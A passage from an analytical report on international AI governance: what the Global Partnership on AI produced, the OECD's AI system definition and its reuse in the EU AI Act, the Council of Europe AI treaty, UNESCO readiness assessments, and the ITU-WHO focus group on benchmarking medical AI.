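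Some documents supported both readings. In a November 2020 presentation, GPAI (2020) called itself "project-oriented" but also said that its members could together "shape the global agenda" on adopting AI responsibly. The 2022 terms of reference kept language from the climate panel about assessing scientific, technical and socio-economic information, but stated that the partnership would concentrate on applying AI and implementing the OECD Principles "rather than on developing high-level AI norms or policy".

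That sentence favoured the governments' side of the argument, but it left a practical problem. A working group studying software that ranks job applicants, for example, could build a tool to check the software for bias, and the terms allowed it to make practical recommendations about using AI. But if the experts concluded that employers should have to run such checks, they would be recommending a law. Practice and policy are hard to separate in a subject where many practical problems have legal remedies.

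Governments still had good reason to insist on the limit, because the OECD already had a committee of officials working on AI policy and the earlier American complaint about duplication still applied. The experts had less reason to accept it, since they were unpaid and, for many of them, influence on policy was probably the main reward. Under the 2022 terms, a working group could publish advice in its own name, but only ministers could make it a recommendation of the partnership.

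## 2020 to 2023: What the Global Partnership produced and who used it

Governments had limited the partnership's experts to applied work, so the experts put most of their effort into projects. By November 2022 they had 13 under way, and they described the aims, results and next steps of each in GPAI's *Multistakeholder Experts Group Plenary Annual Report*, written for the member governments ahead of the Tokyo summit.

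The responsible AI group was the largest, with 64 experts from 25 countries plus 11 observers. The data governance group had 43 members from 22 countries, including six observers, and the innovation and commercialisation group had 42 experts. The entry for the future of work group repeats the responsible AI group's figures, evidently by mistake, but the membership list names 36 people. Many members were academics. Others came from governments, trade unions in Germany and Denmark, and companies, including Jack Clark of Anthropic and Pushmeet Kohli of DeepMind, but nobody on the list was from OpenAI.

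Experts and ministers met at a yearly summit, held online by Montreal in 2020, partly online in Paris in 2021, and in person in Tokyo in 2022 and New Delhi in 2023. CEIMIA, the Montreal support centre, organised nine sessions in Tokyo and seven in New Delhi at which experts and outside partners presented their projects. Ministers seem to have taken a more formal part from Tokyo onwards, since the earliest joint ministerial statement listed in the OECD's *GPAI Declarations* dates from that summit. In Paris, Macron had told the experts that governments were counting on them and would then decide on common rules. A year later the experts quoted that speech when they asked governments to take up their projects.

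### From a climate roadmap to electricity data

The partnership's best-documented tool grew out of its climate project. The experts first asked how governments could use AI to cut emissions and protect wildlife. In 2021 they wrote a roadmap of recommendations and presented it at COP26, that year's UN climate conference. They then started three follow-up projects. They studied how to measure the environmental impact of AI computing with the OECD. They also wrote guidance to prepare industries for AI, beginning with electricity, and worked on a second roadmap, this one on biodiversity.

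The recommendation that went furthest concerned data. Britain's business and energy department planned with the Centre for AI and Climate, a British group, to build a shared store of data for AI developers working on net zero. The result appears to be Weave, an open platform for British electricity data. According to CEIMIA's *Rapport d'activités* for the year to March 2025, CEIMIA developed Weave with the same group, using more than £1.2 million from the British government. The link is an inference from the matching partners, funder and purpose.

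Smart meters record a home's electricity use every half hour. The companies that run Britain's local networks add up the readings for all the homes on each feeder, the low-voltage cable that serves them, which hides individual households' use. Weave's software collects these totals, converts them to a common file format and posts them for anyone to download. *Weave Half Hourly Energy Consumption*, on the data portal of the network operator SSEN, lists 100,000 feeders and two million meters from four operators, or about 20 meters a feeder. Engineers and researchers can use data like these to study when and where demand is likely to rise.

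People in more than 40 countries have downloaded the data, CEIMIA reported, and programmers worked with it at hackathons at Columbia University and in the British prime minister's office. An innovation centre scheduled a webinar in April 2025 for network companies, developers and researchers, with examples of successful uses, according to Energy Systems Catapult's *Weave* (2025). This is evidence of real interest, but it does not establish that a network company plans its cables differently. The project also looks fragile. One programmer wrote all 133 recorded changes to Weave's code and made only one of them in the year to spring 2026, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Weave*, a profile of the software. A finished tool may need few changes, and automatic updates continued, but a service that depends on one person can lapse easily.

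Smart Data Research UK (2026), a public programme, funds a separate service called SENSE that offers smart-meter data from five network operators. In March 2026 the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero asked companies which datasets would help them build AI for the energy system and what kept them from getting the data. The department's *Data for AI in the energy system* (2026) mentions Smart Data Research UK but neither Weave nor the Global Partnership, although the department had inherited the energy work of the ministry that backed the original plan. It uses the OECD's definition of an AI system.

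### Social media, private data and data trusts

In their social media project, the experts wanted to know whether recommender systems, which choose the posts a user sees, draw people towards harmful content. They needed access that only companies could give, because outsiders can collect posts but cannot easily see what the system showed each user or how the user then behaved.

The experts therefore proposed that the companies study their own systems, with outsiders helping to define the questions, and publish the results in a form that protected users' data and trade secrets. They started with terrorist and violent extremist material because governments and companies were already discussing it through the Christchurch Call, a set of commitments that followed the 2019 attacks on mosques in New Zealand, and the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, which technology companies founded.

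In their 2022 report, the experts said they had successfully pushed for pilot projects in both forums. But they were still arguing for the studies themselves, and their plan for 2023 included finding a social media company to take part in one. After two years they had produced a research design. It was good and could have informed the social media laws that several governments were drafting, but any company could stop it by declining to take part.

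Hospitals, companies and governments often refuse to pool data for fear of exposing it, and privacy-enhancing technologies offered a way around this problem. The data governance group set out to demonstrate that the technologies worked, write guidance for analysts and prepare guidelines for wider adoption. It chose pandemics and sustainable transport as test cases, and Singapore's media and technology regulator agreed to support the demonstrations. The group also set up a forum where people working on similar projects could share their experience.

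By March 2024 CEIMIA had delivered an introductory technical demonstration, which it called the first by a multilateral collaboration. A demonstration shows that a technique can work, but a health agency would still have to build it into its own systems and persuade its lawyers. Other groups were also working on the subject, and the experts pointed to an American and British prize competition and a UN laboratory. If governments do adopt these technologies, it will be hard to say whose work convinced them.

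The project on data trusts produced a more doubtful result. The experts wanted to know whether trusts could let communities share data for public purposes while keeping control of it. They reviewed existing designs and the laws that would support them. They then worked with the Open Data Institute in Britain, the Aapti Institute in India and others to explore how a trust might serve cyclists in London, small farmers in India and people displaced by climate change in Peru.

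The experts described this as evidence that data institutions were feasible, but they did not report that any trust was operating. They found that trusts needed lasting funding and suitable laws. They then widened the project to any institution that looks after data for others, including statistics offices and cooperatives, and turned to climate migration around Lake Chad. Thomas Nkoudou, a researcher from Cameroon working with CEIMIA, asked refugees and the organisations that support them what they would want from such an institution. The change was sensible, and it suggests the experts had come to doubt that a new legal form was the best place to start.

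### AI in the workplace

The future of work group began by interviewing companies about how they used AI, including questions on training and bias. Over three years, experts and student volunteers collected 140 cases from more than 15 countries, and students from Canada, Europe and Japan did many of the interviews. The group was also building a website, the AI Living Lab, where workers could try AI tools and companies could find guidance. Students from India helped make the prototype.

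The group drew on this and other material to write ten principles for fair work with AI, after consulting governments, employers and workers. The principles covered areas including safety, equity and creating lasting jobs. The experts wanted outsiders to be able to score employers against them, using a method from the Fairwork foundation, which rates working conditions. Their next step was to follow one organisation as it put the principles into practice.

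The case collection is useful raw material, especially as few researchers were comparing workplaces across so many countries, but it is a weak basis for general claims. Companies had to agree to the interviews, and those with embarrassing systems had little reason to, which weakens the experts' argument that gathering the cases themselves ensured neutrality. The 140 cases also covered 15 countries and every sector of the economy, an average of fewer than ten per country.

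### Foundation models before and after ChatGPT

The experts recognised the importance of large AI models early, though they did not act on it quickly. Their November 2022 report, which preceded the release of ChatGPT, included a passage on foundation models, the large models that developers adapt to many tasks, such as generating text. They warned that these models were opaque and hard to control, and that criminals could use them for fraud and misinformation. They also noted that companies did most of the research because it took so much computing power, and that the models raised unsettled questions about liability and intellectual property.

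However, none of the 18 projects that the experts listed for 2023 was about foundation models. The experts wanted governments to regulate more nimbly, and their immediate response was a project on regulatory sandboxes, in which developers test new technology under supervision. The project centred on government purchasing. The idea was reasonable for AI in general, but governments would not have learned much from it about what a large language model could do or how to test it.

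The partnership turned to the subject in earnest at its September 2023 workshop in Montreal. Nearly 110 people attended, including 59 officials from 18 countries and 19 of the partnership's roughly 150 experts. Over two days they drafted outline work plans and also discussed AI and the environment. In October Alan Paic, who headed the secretariat, presented a planned international competition for ways to build trust in the age of generative AI, according to Digital Watch's *GPAI* (2023), a machine-written summary of a session at a UN internet forum. Teams would propose ideas, build prototypes, and then test the best of them at scale. At the same session a Japanese official said Japan would provide money and staff for the proposed centre in Tokyo.

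At the end of 2023, a year after ChatGPT's release, most of the partnership's work on generative AI was therefore still at the planning stage. CEIMIA was still promoting the competition at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. By the time the work plans were ready, governments had taken their most urgent questions about advanced AI to other forums.

### What the output counts include

In March 2024 CEIMIA, the partnership's Montreal centre, counted 50 deliverables from 28 projects and classed 34 of them as applied. A year later it counted 87 since 2021, 35 of them from the latest year, which leaves 52 from earlier years, slightly more than the first count. By either count, the centre had produced only about 50 outputs before the partnership joined the OECD's work in July 2024. The total of 87 includes work from after the merger, so it overstates what the centre produced while the partnership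 was independent.

The figure is also too broad because it combines the partnership's projects with CEIMIA's own, one of which aims to make French-language culture from Quebec easier to find on streaming services. But it leaves out most of the work of two of the four groups, which the Paris centre supported, including the workplace projects and the tools for small businesses.

Outputs also vary greatly in size. By November 2022 the project on data justice (the fair treatment of communities in the collection and use of data) had produced guides for three audiences, 12 reports by partner organisations, two short primers, a policy brief, a video, a literature review and several reference lists. These could count as one output or more than 20. In the introduction to the 2025 report, the director described all 35 of the year's outputs as practical tools, although a year earlier CEIMIA had classed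 about a third of its deliverables as not applied.

CEIMIA's budget helps explain why so much of the work stopped at a report or a prototype. By March 2024, CEIMIA had put a little over C$3.5 million in seed funding into its 28 projects, an average of about C$125,000 each. That pays for a study, or for part of one developer's time over a couple of years. Turning a prototype into a service that a ministry can rely on costs much more, and the experts had to look for a government or donor to fund it.

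The count of users is more important, but harder to interpret. CEIMIA says that more than 60 organisations have tested or adopted the results of its projects since 2021, so a group that tried a checklist once would presumably count the same as a ministry that changed its procedures. CEIMIA also counts 327 international and 66 national partnerships in its projects, each with a contribution of money or other resources. On these figures, the projects had more than six times as many partnerships as organisations that tested or adopted their results, and some of the partners were probably among those organisations.

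A few of the users are known. With technical support from Singapore's national AI programme, the innovation group built a website that helps small businesses judge how ready they are for AI and find suppliers. France, Germany, Poland and Singapore tested it. After 2023 the state of Jigawa in Nigeria, Turkey's digital transformation office and Uruguay's e-government agency tried out a roadmap for public bodies that are deciding whether and how to share their data with AI developers, and CEIMIA used the lessons to improve it. The founders had users like these in mind, and the roadmap is a good example of turning principles into steps an official can follow. It is unclear whether any of the governments kept using the tools after the trials.

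### Laws, standards and budgets

The boldest claim about the partnership's influence comes from Digital Watch's summary of Paic's remarks at the October 2023 session, which states that some countries had written the partnership's guidelines into their laws. The claim follows a passage about detection mechanisms at AI companies, which probably means tools for identifying AI-generated material. The summary names no country or law, and it is unreliable because the software that wrote it treated "GPAI" and "GPI" as two separate organisations. The claim may be true, because Paic was well placed to know, but it cannot count as evidence without the name of a law.

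There is less evidence about the partnership's influence on standards. The data governance group hoped that its guidelines on privacy technologies would feed into international standards, and CEIMIA lists the International Organization for Standardization among the bodies whose committees it has joined. Committee membership gives an organisation a chance to influence a standard, but it does not show that the standard used the partnership's work.

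The strongest evidence that governments used the work is in their budgets. The British government put money into building the data store that the climate experts had recommended, and Singapore paid for the privacy demonstrations. Both were founding members, so they were partly paying for projects they had helped to shape. The spending is still some evidence of use, because most members did not pay for even the projects they had helped to shape.

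The experts were aware of the problem. Their main recommendation in 2022 was that member governments adopt projects, by joining a project's steering group or helping to pay for its expansion. The four collaborations they gave as models involved the governments of only two of the partnership's 25 members, Britain in three cases and Singapore in the fourth.

Governments could have followed the other recommendations without changing anything. Ten of the 12 asked members to "consider" something, and one of those asked them to consider the merits of either a formal framework for regulating AI or industry guidelines. The European Union had by then been working on its AI Act for more than a year. Such advice also makes it hard for researchers to trace its influence. The experts were in a difficult position because members had told them to leave policy to others, but vague advice gave governments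 little reason to change their minds.

Andrew Wyckoff, whose Brookings article found "a dearth of useful outputs" from the partnership, credited the OECD's expert network with practical tools such as a scheme for classifying AI systems. He had been a director at the OECD when the partnership began, so he was comparing a former rival with his own organisation. He did not list the partnership's outputs or say which ones he had found wanting. In 2022, the partnership's experts had named Brookings itself among the institutions where their climate report had gained a footing.

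Joanna Shields, the technology executive who chaired the experts until late 2022, saw the same work as "useful, practical tools" that governments had yet to put into action. She asked members to trust the experts more and let their knowledge guide policy. She had an interest too, because she had led the group she was praising.

The record does not fully support either Wyckoff or Shields. The experts produced a good deal, including some things that a well-run ministry could have used. Wyckoff's "dearth" is therefore too strong a word for the number of outputs, though it is nearly right for the outputs that governments used. Shields mainly blamed governments, but several of the projects had no obvious official waiting for the result. The British electricity data and the Singapore privacy trials went further because a government had joined the work and paid for it before the experts finished.

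## 2019 to 2026: Committees inside the OECD, the Council of Europe and UNESCO

The Global Partnership's experts usually finished a tool and then looked for officials to adopt it. At the OECD, the Council of Europe and UNESCO, governments first asked for a particular kind of text, and committees of experts and officials then wrote it.

### The OECD and the definition of an AI system

In 2020 the OECD launched its AI Policy Observatory, a public website that tracks what governments do about AI, and the Network of Experts on AI, whose members advised on applying the OECD Principles. According to the OECD's timeline, governments added the Working Party on AI Governance, a standing committee of national officials, in March 2022. The OECD calls it AIGO, a name it had already used for the expert group that prepared the Principles in 2018. Unlike the experts, who only gave advice, the officials negotiate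 for their governments, and the texts they agree on can go to the OECD's Council for adoption.

The observatory's database covers AI policies from almost 70 countries, many more than the OECD has members. In February 2022 the OECD published a framework for classifying AI systems by the people they affect, their economic setting, their data, their model and their task. A program that recommends films and one that ranks asylum claims might use similar models, but an official who filled in the headings on people and economic setting would see why only the second needs close supervision. A separate monitor collects news reports of incidents in which AI caused harm. It helps analysts spot kinds of failure, but its totals are a poor measure of how much harm AI does because they rise when journalists pay more attention to AI.

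The part of this work that has most clearly influenced the law is a two-sentence definition of an "AI system". OECD countries began work on it in 2018. They defined "AI system" rather than "AI" because policies can apply to a system, according to the OECD's *What is AI?*. The broader term is harder to use consistently. For example, software that reads printed text uses textbook AI methods, but most people stopped thinking of it as AI once it became familiar.

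The 2019 Recommendation contained the first version of the OECD's definition of an AI system and required a report within five years on how governments were applying the Principles. While preparing that report, delegates decided that the definition could not wait and revised it first, according to an OECD post on the change. The Council approved the new wording on 8 November 2023. Seven months later the EU enacted its AI Act, which has its own definition.

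| Element | OECD, 2019 | OECD, November 2023 | EU AI Act, June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objectives | "human-defined objectives" | "explicit or implicit objectives" | "explicit or implicit objectives" |
| What the system does | Makes predictions, recommendations or decisions | "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" | Same words as the OECD in 2023 |
| Kinds of output | Predictions, recommendations, decisions | Adds "content" | Includes "content" |
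| What it can influence | "real or virtual environments" | "physical or virtual environments" | "physical or virtual environments" |
| Autonomy | "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" | Systems "vary in their levels of autonomy" | "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" |
| Adaptiveness | Not mentioned | Systems also vary in "adaptiveness after deployment" | "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment" |

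The change to the objectives mattered most. "Human-defined" suited a chess program, whose programmers write down what counts as winning, but it fit large language models poorly. Nobody explicitly programmed ChatGPT's objectives; the model acquired them partly by imitating human text and partly through training on people's feedback. A lawyer could have argued that such a system fell outside the 2019 definition. The word "infers" covers both the stage when developers derive a system's model from data and the moment when a user types a question. Adding "content" changed less, since the OECD already regarded text and images as kinds of prediction, recommendation or decision, but it removed any doubt that the definition covered generative AI.

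EU lawmakers copied most of the OECD's definition. The binding text in the European Commission's *Article 3* shares an unbroken run of 30 words with it. The lawmakers gave their reason in a recital, the part of an EU law that explains its purpose. They wrote that the definition should be "closely aligned with the work of international organisations working on AI", in the passage reproduced as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 12*. They did not name the OECD, but the wording leaves no real doubt that they meant it. The copied text and the stated reason together show that the OECD directly influenced the law.

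The EU also influenced the OECD. In its post, the OECD gave alignment with the EU and Japan as a strategic reason for acting when it did, and added that alignment would strengthen its own position in AI governance. In November 2023, Digital Watch's *OECD's updated AI definition paves the way for EU's comprehensive AI regulation* reported that the OECD expected the EU to use the text. Most EU governments were also OECD members, and they settled the wording there partly because the EU was about to need it.

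The two definitions still differ. The OECD dropped the phrase about operating with varying levels of autonomy because it could be read as describing one system whose autonomy changes over time. The EU kept the phrase and applied it to "a machine-based system", in the singular, which encourages that reading. Recital 12 reduces that risk by defining the phrase as some independence from human involvement. It also excludes software that only carries out rules written entirely by people. A program that applies fixed tax rates to a salary is therefore outside the Act, while one that reasons from encoded medical knowledge can be inside it.

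The OECD drew no such line. In an explanatory memorandum, the OECD (2024) clarified the wording for its own Recommendation. Its staff described the definition as covering everything from simple to complex systems and expected regulators to add their own criteria for particular uses. In the EU, the Court of Justice has the final say on what the definition means. The European Commission's *Commission guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) are not binding and warn against applying the definition mechanically. Although governments have agreed on the wording, the same software sold in Paris and Tokyo could still count as AI in only one of them.

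### The Council of Europe's treaty

The Council of Europe also used the OECD's definition, taking the November 2023 text for its AI convention. The drafters chose it because of the quality of the OECD's work and because shared terms would make different AI laws easier to reconcile, according to the convention's explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024). The report also contains a thirteen-word phrase about human-written rules that appears in the AI Act's recital. The negotiators listed the Act among the texts they had taken into account, so the phrase probably came from the EU law.

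In its feasibility study of December 2020, CAHAI, the Council of Europe's first AI committee, compared an ordinary convention, with specific duties and individual rights, to a framework convention, with broad principles that each state applies in its own way. The committee saw advantages in a framework convention because detailed rules might be premature, more states would accept general ones, and rigid law could obstruct innovation. A year later it delivered a paper on the possible contents of a treaty. Ministers then told its successor, the Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI), to write a framework convention that would be "conducive to innovation".

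According to the explanatory report, eleven states negotiated alongside the Council of Europe's members and the EU. They were the United States, Canada, Mexico, Costa Rica, Peru, Uruguay, Argentina, Japan, Australia, Israel and the Holy See. Representatives of 68 civil society and industry groups attended as observers. The committee met in ten plenary sessions between April 2022 and March 2024, but a smaller drafting group settled the contentious points in private.

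Vladislava Stoyanova, a law professor at Lund University, compared the convention's published drafts in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The June 2022 draft applied to AI activities by both public bodies and companies. It also gave people affected by AI specific rights, including access to the relevant records, review by a human, and knowledge that they were dealing with a machine. In July 2023 the negotiators removed the direct rules for companies and nearly all the individual rights. They kept a right to know that one is interacting with AI, but it is not in the final text. They were still far from agreement in December 2023, when the draft offered several alternative versions of a single paragraph on privacy.

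Campaigners blamed the United States for the weaker text. They also objected that American negotiators had got non-governmental organisations excluded from the drafting group, as the news site Euractiv had reported. It is plausible that the United States weakened the text, because a country without a general AI law had an interest in avoiding rules for its companies, and the final clause on companies suits such a country. But the committee kept governments' positions confidential, and when Stoyanova asked for the preparatory documents in April 2025, its staff refused. She notes that this is normal at the Council of Europe, whose ministers in 1965 rejected a proposal to publish such papers. The committee's chair, Thomas Schneider, defended the practice, saying delegates must be able to take positions without being quoted.

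The involvement of non-European negotiators also does not explain the treaty's looser form, because CAHAI had made the case for it in 2020 and recommended a text that states outside Europe could join. European governments had their own reasons for caution. The EU was negotiating the AI Act at the same time and had little interest in a treaty that contradicted it.

### What the treaty requires

If a government agency uses software to pick out benefit claims for investigation, the treaty covers the software from its design to its retirement, including any contractor's work for the agency. The government must have measures to protect claimants' dignity, privacy and equality, to keep the software reliable and open to oversight, and to make someone accountable for its effects. It must also assess the risks and provide remedies for people whose rights the software harms. The effort required can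 vary with the severity and likelihood of the harm.

Each state must "adopt or maintain" such measures, so a country whose laws on discrimination and data protection already meet this requirement need not pass a new one. Administrative guidance may also be enough. According to the explanatory report, the treaty is meant to apply existing human rights to AI, not to create new ones. States that join will report to a conference of the parties, which can discuss failures but cannot punish them.

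This makes the treaty look weak, and it is vaguer than the AI Act, which sorts AI systems into categories of risk and attaches duties to each. The treaty leaves the sorting to governments. Stoyanova argues that vague obligations are not necessarily weaker. The European Court of Human Rights often uses other Council of Europe treaties to interpret the European Convention on Human Rights, and it could use the AI principles in the same way. The treaty might then help a claimant who lost benefits because of faulty software in a case about privacy or a fair hearing. This depends on judges, and it leaves out the non-European signatories, which are not subject to the court.

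A separate clause covers private companies that do not act for the state. Each government must "address risks and impacts" from these companies' use of AI. It may apply the treaty's principles to them or take "other appropriate measures", which can include voluntary ones, and it must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies. Norway chose to apply the principles, and the EU will do so through the AI Act, according to the Dutch Treaty Database. Ukraine chose other measures. The other 18 signatories had made no declaration by October 2026, but those that have not yet ratified can still make one when they do.

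Members of the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, or PACE, had always wanted the treaty to cover companies, but they still welcomed the draft in 2024. On paper, the treaty gives governments two distinct options for dealing with companies, but Stoyanova finds it hard to say where one ends and the other begins, since either can rest on laws a country already has. The drafters expected governments that chose the looser option to tighten it over time, but the treaty sets no date for this.

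Governments kept more discretion for their security services. A state need not apply the treaty to activities that protect its national security interests, whether an agency or a contractor carries them out, though other human rights law still applies. The treaty does cover ordinary policing, and it covers systems with both civilian and security uses when the state is not using them for security. In practice, the state will often be the first to decide which uses count as security. The treaty excludes defence because the Council of Europe's founding statute puts it outside the organisation's remit, and the drafters copied the statute's wording. Research is also exempt, provided that the system has not been made available for use and the tests could not interfere with people's rights.

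### Signatures and ratification

By October 2026, the EU and 20 states had signed the treaty. Fifteen of those states are Council of Europe members outside the EU: Albania, Andorra, Armenia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Georgia, Iceland, Liechtenstein, Moldova, Montenegro, North Macedonia, Norway, San Marino, Switzerland, Ukraine and Britain. The other four non-EU members, Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia and Turkey, had not signed. The remaining five signatories were Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. Six of the eleven countries outside the Council that helped negotiate the treaty, including Australia and Mexico, had not signed it.

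No EU government has signed the treaty separately, because the EU is handling it for all 27. The EU ratified in May 2026, but the treaty still needs three ratifications from Council of Europe members before it can enter into force. If EU governments continue to leave the treaty to the EU, all three must come from the 19 members outside the EU. Non-members that took no part in the negotiations, such as India and Brazil, can join only after the treaty is in force, and only by invitation.

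Two years without entry into force is not unusual for a treaty. The Council of Europe's data protection convention opened for signature in January 1981 and entered into force in 1985, and 55 countries have since ratified it. The AI treaty's backers can reasonably cite this precedent, although AI has changed far more since 2024 than data processing did in the early 1980s.

The committee meanwhile wrote guidance that governments could use immediately. In November 2024 it adopted HUDERIA, a non-binding method for assessing the effects of AI systems on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Council of Europe's Committee on Artificial Intelligence adopted HUDERIA Methodology*. At its last meeting, a year later, it added structured questions to help officials identify risks in a particular setting, according to the Council of Europe's *CAI Concludes with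 Final Plenary Meeting* (2025). The Council of Europe now offers HUDERIA training for health services and local authorities. The steering committee that took over in January 2026 has scheduled its third full meeting for April 2027, according to the Council of Europe's *Meetings of the CDNET*, and a working group is preparing a study of trends in the field.

### UNESCO's recommendation and its country assessments

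UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence covers more subjects than the OECD's or the Council of Europe's texts. It has chapters on the environment, gender, culture and education as well as data and governance, and it tells states not to use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance. Its effect depends on how member states act on it, and many of them had few officials who worked on AI.

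UNESCO launched two assessment tools in Prague on 13 December 2022, according to a UNESCO document on its approach to AI policy. The Readiness Assessment Methodology examines a country's laws, institutions, technical capacity and the skills of its civil servants. The Ethical Impact Assessment is for individual AI systems. A health ministry could use it, for example, before buying software that reads X-rays.

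Chile was the first country to complete and publish a readiness assessment. UNESCO hired a Chilean consulting firm, Foresight, which worked with a government ministry through four phases in under a year, according to indicelatam.cl, the site of a Latin American AI index. In India, a law firm helped UNESCO and the government consult more than 600 people from government, universities, companies and civil society, according to Digital Watch's *AI Readiness Assessment Report highlights India's progress and gaps in ethical AI* (2026). The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, an American charity, supported that work, CADE reported.

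About 50 countries were using the method when indicelatam.cl counted them, 14 of them in Latin America. The total is roughly a quarter of the states that adopted the Recommendation, and it matches the target of more than 50 countries that UNESCO announced when it published the method, according to ITEdgeNews' *UNESCO to support more than 50 countries in designing ethical AI policy*. It includes governments that had only begun. Ukraine's assessment started with a public event in Kyiv, which *AI Readiness Assessment in Ukraine*, an account by the consultants PMCG, describes as the launch of the project. Bangladesh's report came out in November 2025.

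Most of the published findings are diagnoses. Cambodia's assessors found that the country had no finalised national AI strategy and that responsibility was split among institutions, according to the summary in the OECD's *Cambodia AI Readiness Assessment (RAM) Report 2025* (2026). They also found that ministries were working on laws on data protection and cybersecurity, and on ethical guidelines. In El Salvador, the assessors praised the legal framework, and Digital Watch's *UNESCO assessment supports ethical AI roadmap in El Salvador* presents the result as an advance for the government's AI agenda. A government that helps run its own assessment has some influence over how it is portrayed, so a critical finding such as Cambodia's is more informative than a favourable one.

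These reports show that governments use UNESCO's method, whereas the Global Partnership could not show that most of its tools were used. The reports do not yet show that the method has influenced policy. Cambodia's eventual strategy will be a fair test, since it may or may not include the assessment's recommendations. None of the figures covers the Ethical Impact Assessment, so we cannot tell from them whether any public body has used it on a real system.

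UNESCO also has a competitor inside the UN. The UN Development Programme completed 26 national AI assessments between 2024 and 2026 and had ten more under way, according to UNDP's *Reading AI Readiness Backwards* (2026). It does them when governments ask, and its country offices already work with many of the same ministries. The two agencies cooperate to some extent, since Bangladesh's UNESCO assessment is on UNDP's website as UNDP's *Bangladesh Artificial Intelligence Readiness Assessment Report* (2025). But a small ministry could still have to answer two similar sets of questions. Overlap worked better for Cambodia's report, which a national official added to the OECD's database, where other governments can find it.

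The United States left UNESCO at the end of 2018, so it was not one of the 193 states that adopted the Recommendation. It rejoined in July 2023, but two years later the State Department announced that it would leave again, with effect from 31 December 2026. Audrey Azoulay, then UNESCO's director-general, put the American contribution at 8% of the organisation's total budget, a serious loss that UNESCO can survive.

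The effect on the Recommendation is probably smaller still. UNESCO drafted it, secured its adoption and designed the assessments while the United States was not a member, and outside donors pay for some of the country work. The larger loss is in reach, because UNESCO can ask its members to report on how they apply the text, and from January 2027 those members will not include the United States, where many of the leading AI companies are based.

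### What the three had that the Global Partnership lacked

All three organisations had permanent staff and regular dues from their members. The Council of Europe's officials could support CAHAI and then CAI without asking governments to fund a new secretariat each time. The Global Partnership had staff at the OECD, but only under a temporary agreement. The OECD and UNESCO did use outside money for extra projects. Germany led and supported an OECD programme on AI and work, which began in 2020, and a charity supported UNESCO's assessment in India. The Global Partnership, however, relied on outside money, or on its two founders, for most of its experts' work.

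Each committee also had a defined text to produce. Ministers asked CAHAI for a feasibility study and CAI for a treaty, and UNESCO's members had asked for a recommendation, so each committee could finish its work and know that it had. The Global Partnership's experts had a broad instruction to connect theory with practice, which no single product could satisfy. But having a defined text is not the whole explanation, because the OECD's observatory has no final product either and is the most secure of these bodies. Its work continues because governments keep making AI policy, and the OECD wants the information for its own work.

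The adoption procedure probably made the most difference. A text from one of the committees went to a governing body that had to accept, amend or reject it, so officials in each capital had to read it and take a position. The partnership's reports did not go through this procedure, so governments could simply ignore a report on data trusts, for example.

That procedure led the Council of Europe's negotiators to drop most of the individual rights from their treaty so that governments would accept it, and the public cannot find out who insisted on the cuts. The Global Partnership's experts kept control of what they wrote, but the committees' procedure gave governments a reason to use the result. Governments that want both expert control and a text they have reason to use need to separate drafting from negotiation, as UNESCO did.

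Some of the apparent difference in influence also comes from how people record it. The negotiators of the AI convention listed the international texts they had taken into account, including the OECD Principles, UNESCO's Recommendation, the EU's AI Act and the G7's 2023 code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, on which companies now report through the OECD. The list includes nothing from the Global Partnership, which had been at work for almost four years when the negotiators finished. Its members had told it not to write norms, so it had none for the negotiators to cite. A method for sharing electricity data would not belong on such a list, even if many engineers used it.

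## 2018 to 2026: Defence, transatlantic, health and UN initiatives

The Council of Europe's ministers set end dates for their AI committees and had successors ready. Outsiders cannot always tell whether smaller initiatives from the same period have ended. The table covers five of them, including an advisory body that the UN promised in 2020 but did not form until 2023.

| Initiative | How it began | Last dated activity | Announced ending | Fate, December 2026 |
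|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITU and WHO focus group on AI for health | Decision of an ITU study group, July 2018 | Closed on 30 September 2023 | Yes, with a named successor | Converted |
| UN advisory body on AI | Secretary-General's promise, June 2020; formed October 2023 | Final report, September 2024 | Finished on delivering its report | Closed |
| EU–US Trade and Technology Council | Joint decision, June 2021 | Ministerial meeting, April 2024 | None known | Dormant |
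| AI Partnership for Defense | Meeting hosted by the Pentagon, September 2020 | Eleventh meeting, June 2025 | None known | Probably dormant |
| GlobalPolicy.AI | Joint launch by eight organisations, September 2021 | Conference session, December 2021 | None known | Uncertain |

### A focus group to test medical AI

In July 2018 a study group of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecoms standards, met in Ljubljana and set up a focus group on AI for health, with the World Health Organization (WHO) as its partner. ITU focus groups are temporary bodies that study a new subject and pass their findings to the parent group, which can turn them into formal standards. Anyone could join this one for free. ITU's *Focus Group on "Artificial Intelligence for Health"* describes its task as establishing a standard way to assess AI that helps with diagnosis, triage or treatment.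 StandICT.eu's *ITU-T*, an entry in a European catalogue of standards work, records that the founders also wanted the group to help WHO write guidance for national governments.

UN DESA's *ITU-WHO Focus Group on Artificial Intelligence for Health (FG-AI4H)*, an entry in the UN's register of development projects, describes the group's aim as a "standardized and transparent benchmarking framework". Benchmarking means giving competing programs the same test and comparing their scores. Suppose several companies sell programs that examine photographs of skin marks and flag possible cancers. Each company measures accuracy on its own photographs, so a hospital cannot compare the results. Under the focus group's approach, doctors and engineers would agree on what such a program receives and what it must return. They would collect photographs with reliable diagnoses and keep them secret, because a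 developer who had seen the test images could train a program on them. The organisers would then run each submitted program on the hidden images and score it.

The choice of score matters as much as the secrecy. Suppose 100 of 1,000 test photographs show cancer and the other 900 show harmless marks. A program flags 90 of the cancers, so its sensitivity is 90%. It also flags 180 of the harmless marks and correctly clears the rest, so its specificity is 80%. Its overall accuracy is 81%, but a useless program that never flagged anything would be 90% accurate, because it would be right about all 900 harmless marks. Engineers therefore need doctors to tell them which mistakes matter most for each disease.

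Even a careful benchmark leaves many questions unanswered. Testing a program on photographs from a few European hospitals would show little about how it performs on patients with darker skin, and a good score on stored images does not prove that patients do better when their doctors use the program. Each disease also needs its own task, test data and scoring rules. ITU reported that the group took on 24 topics, from neurology and radiology to outbreak detection. That was ambitious for a temporary group with open membership.

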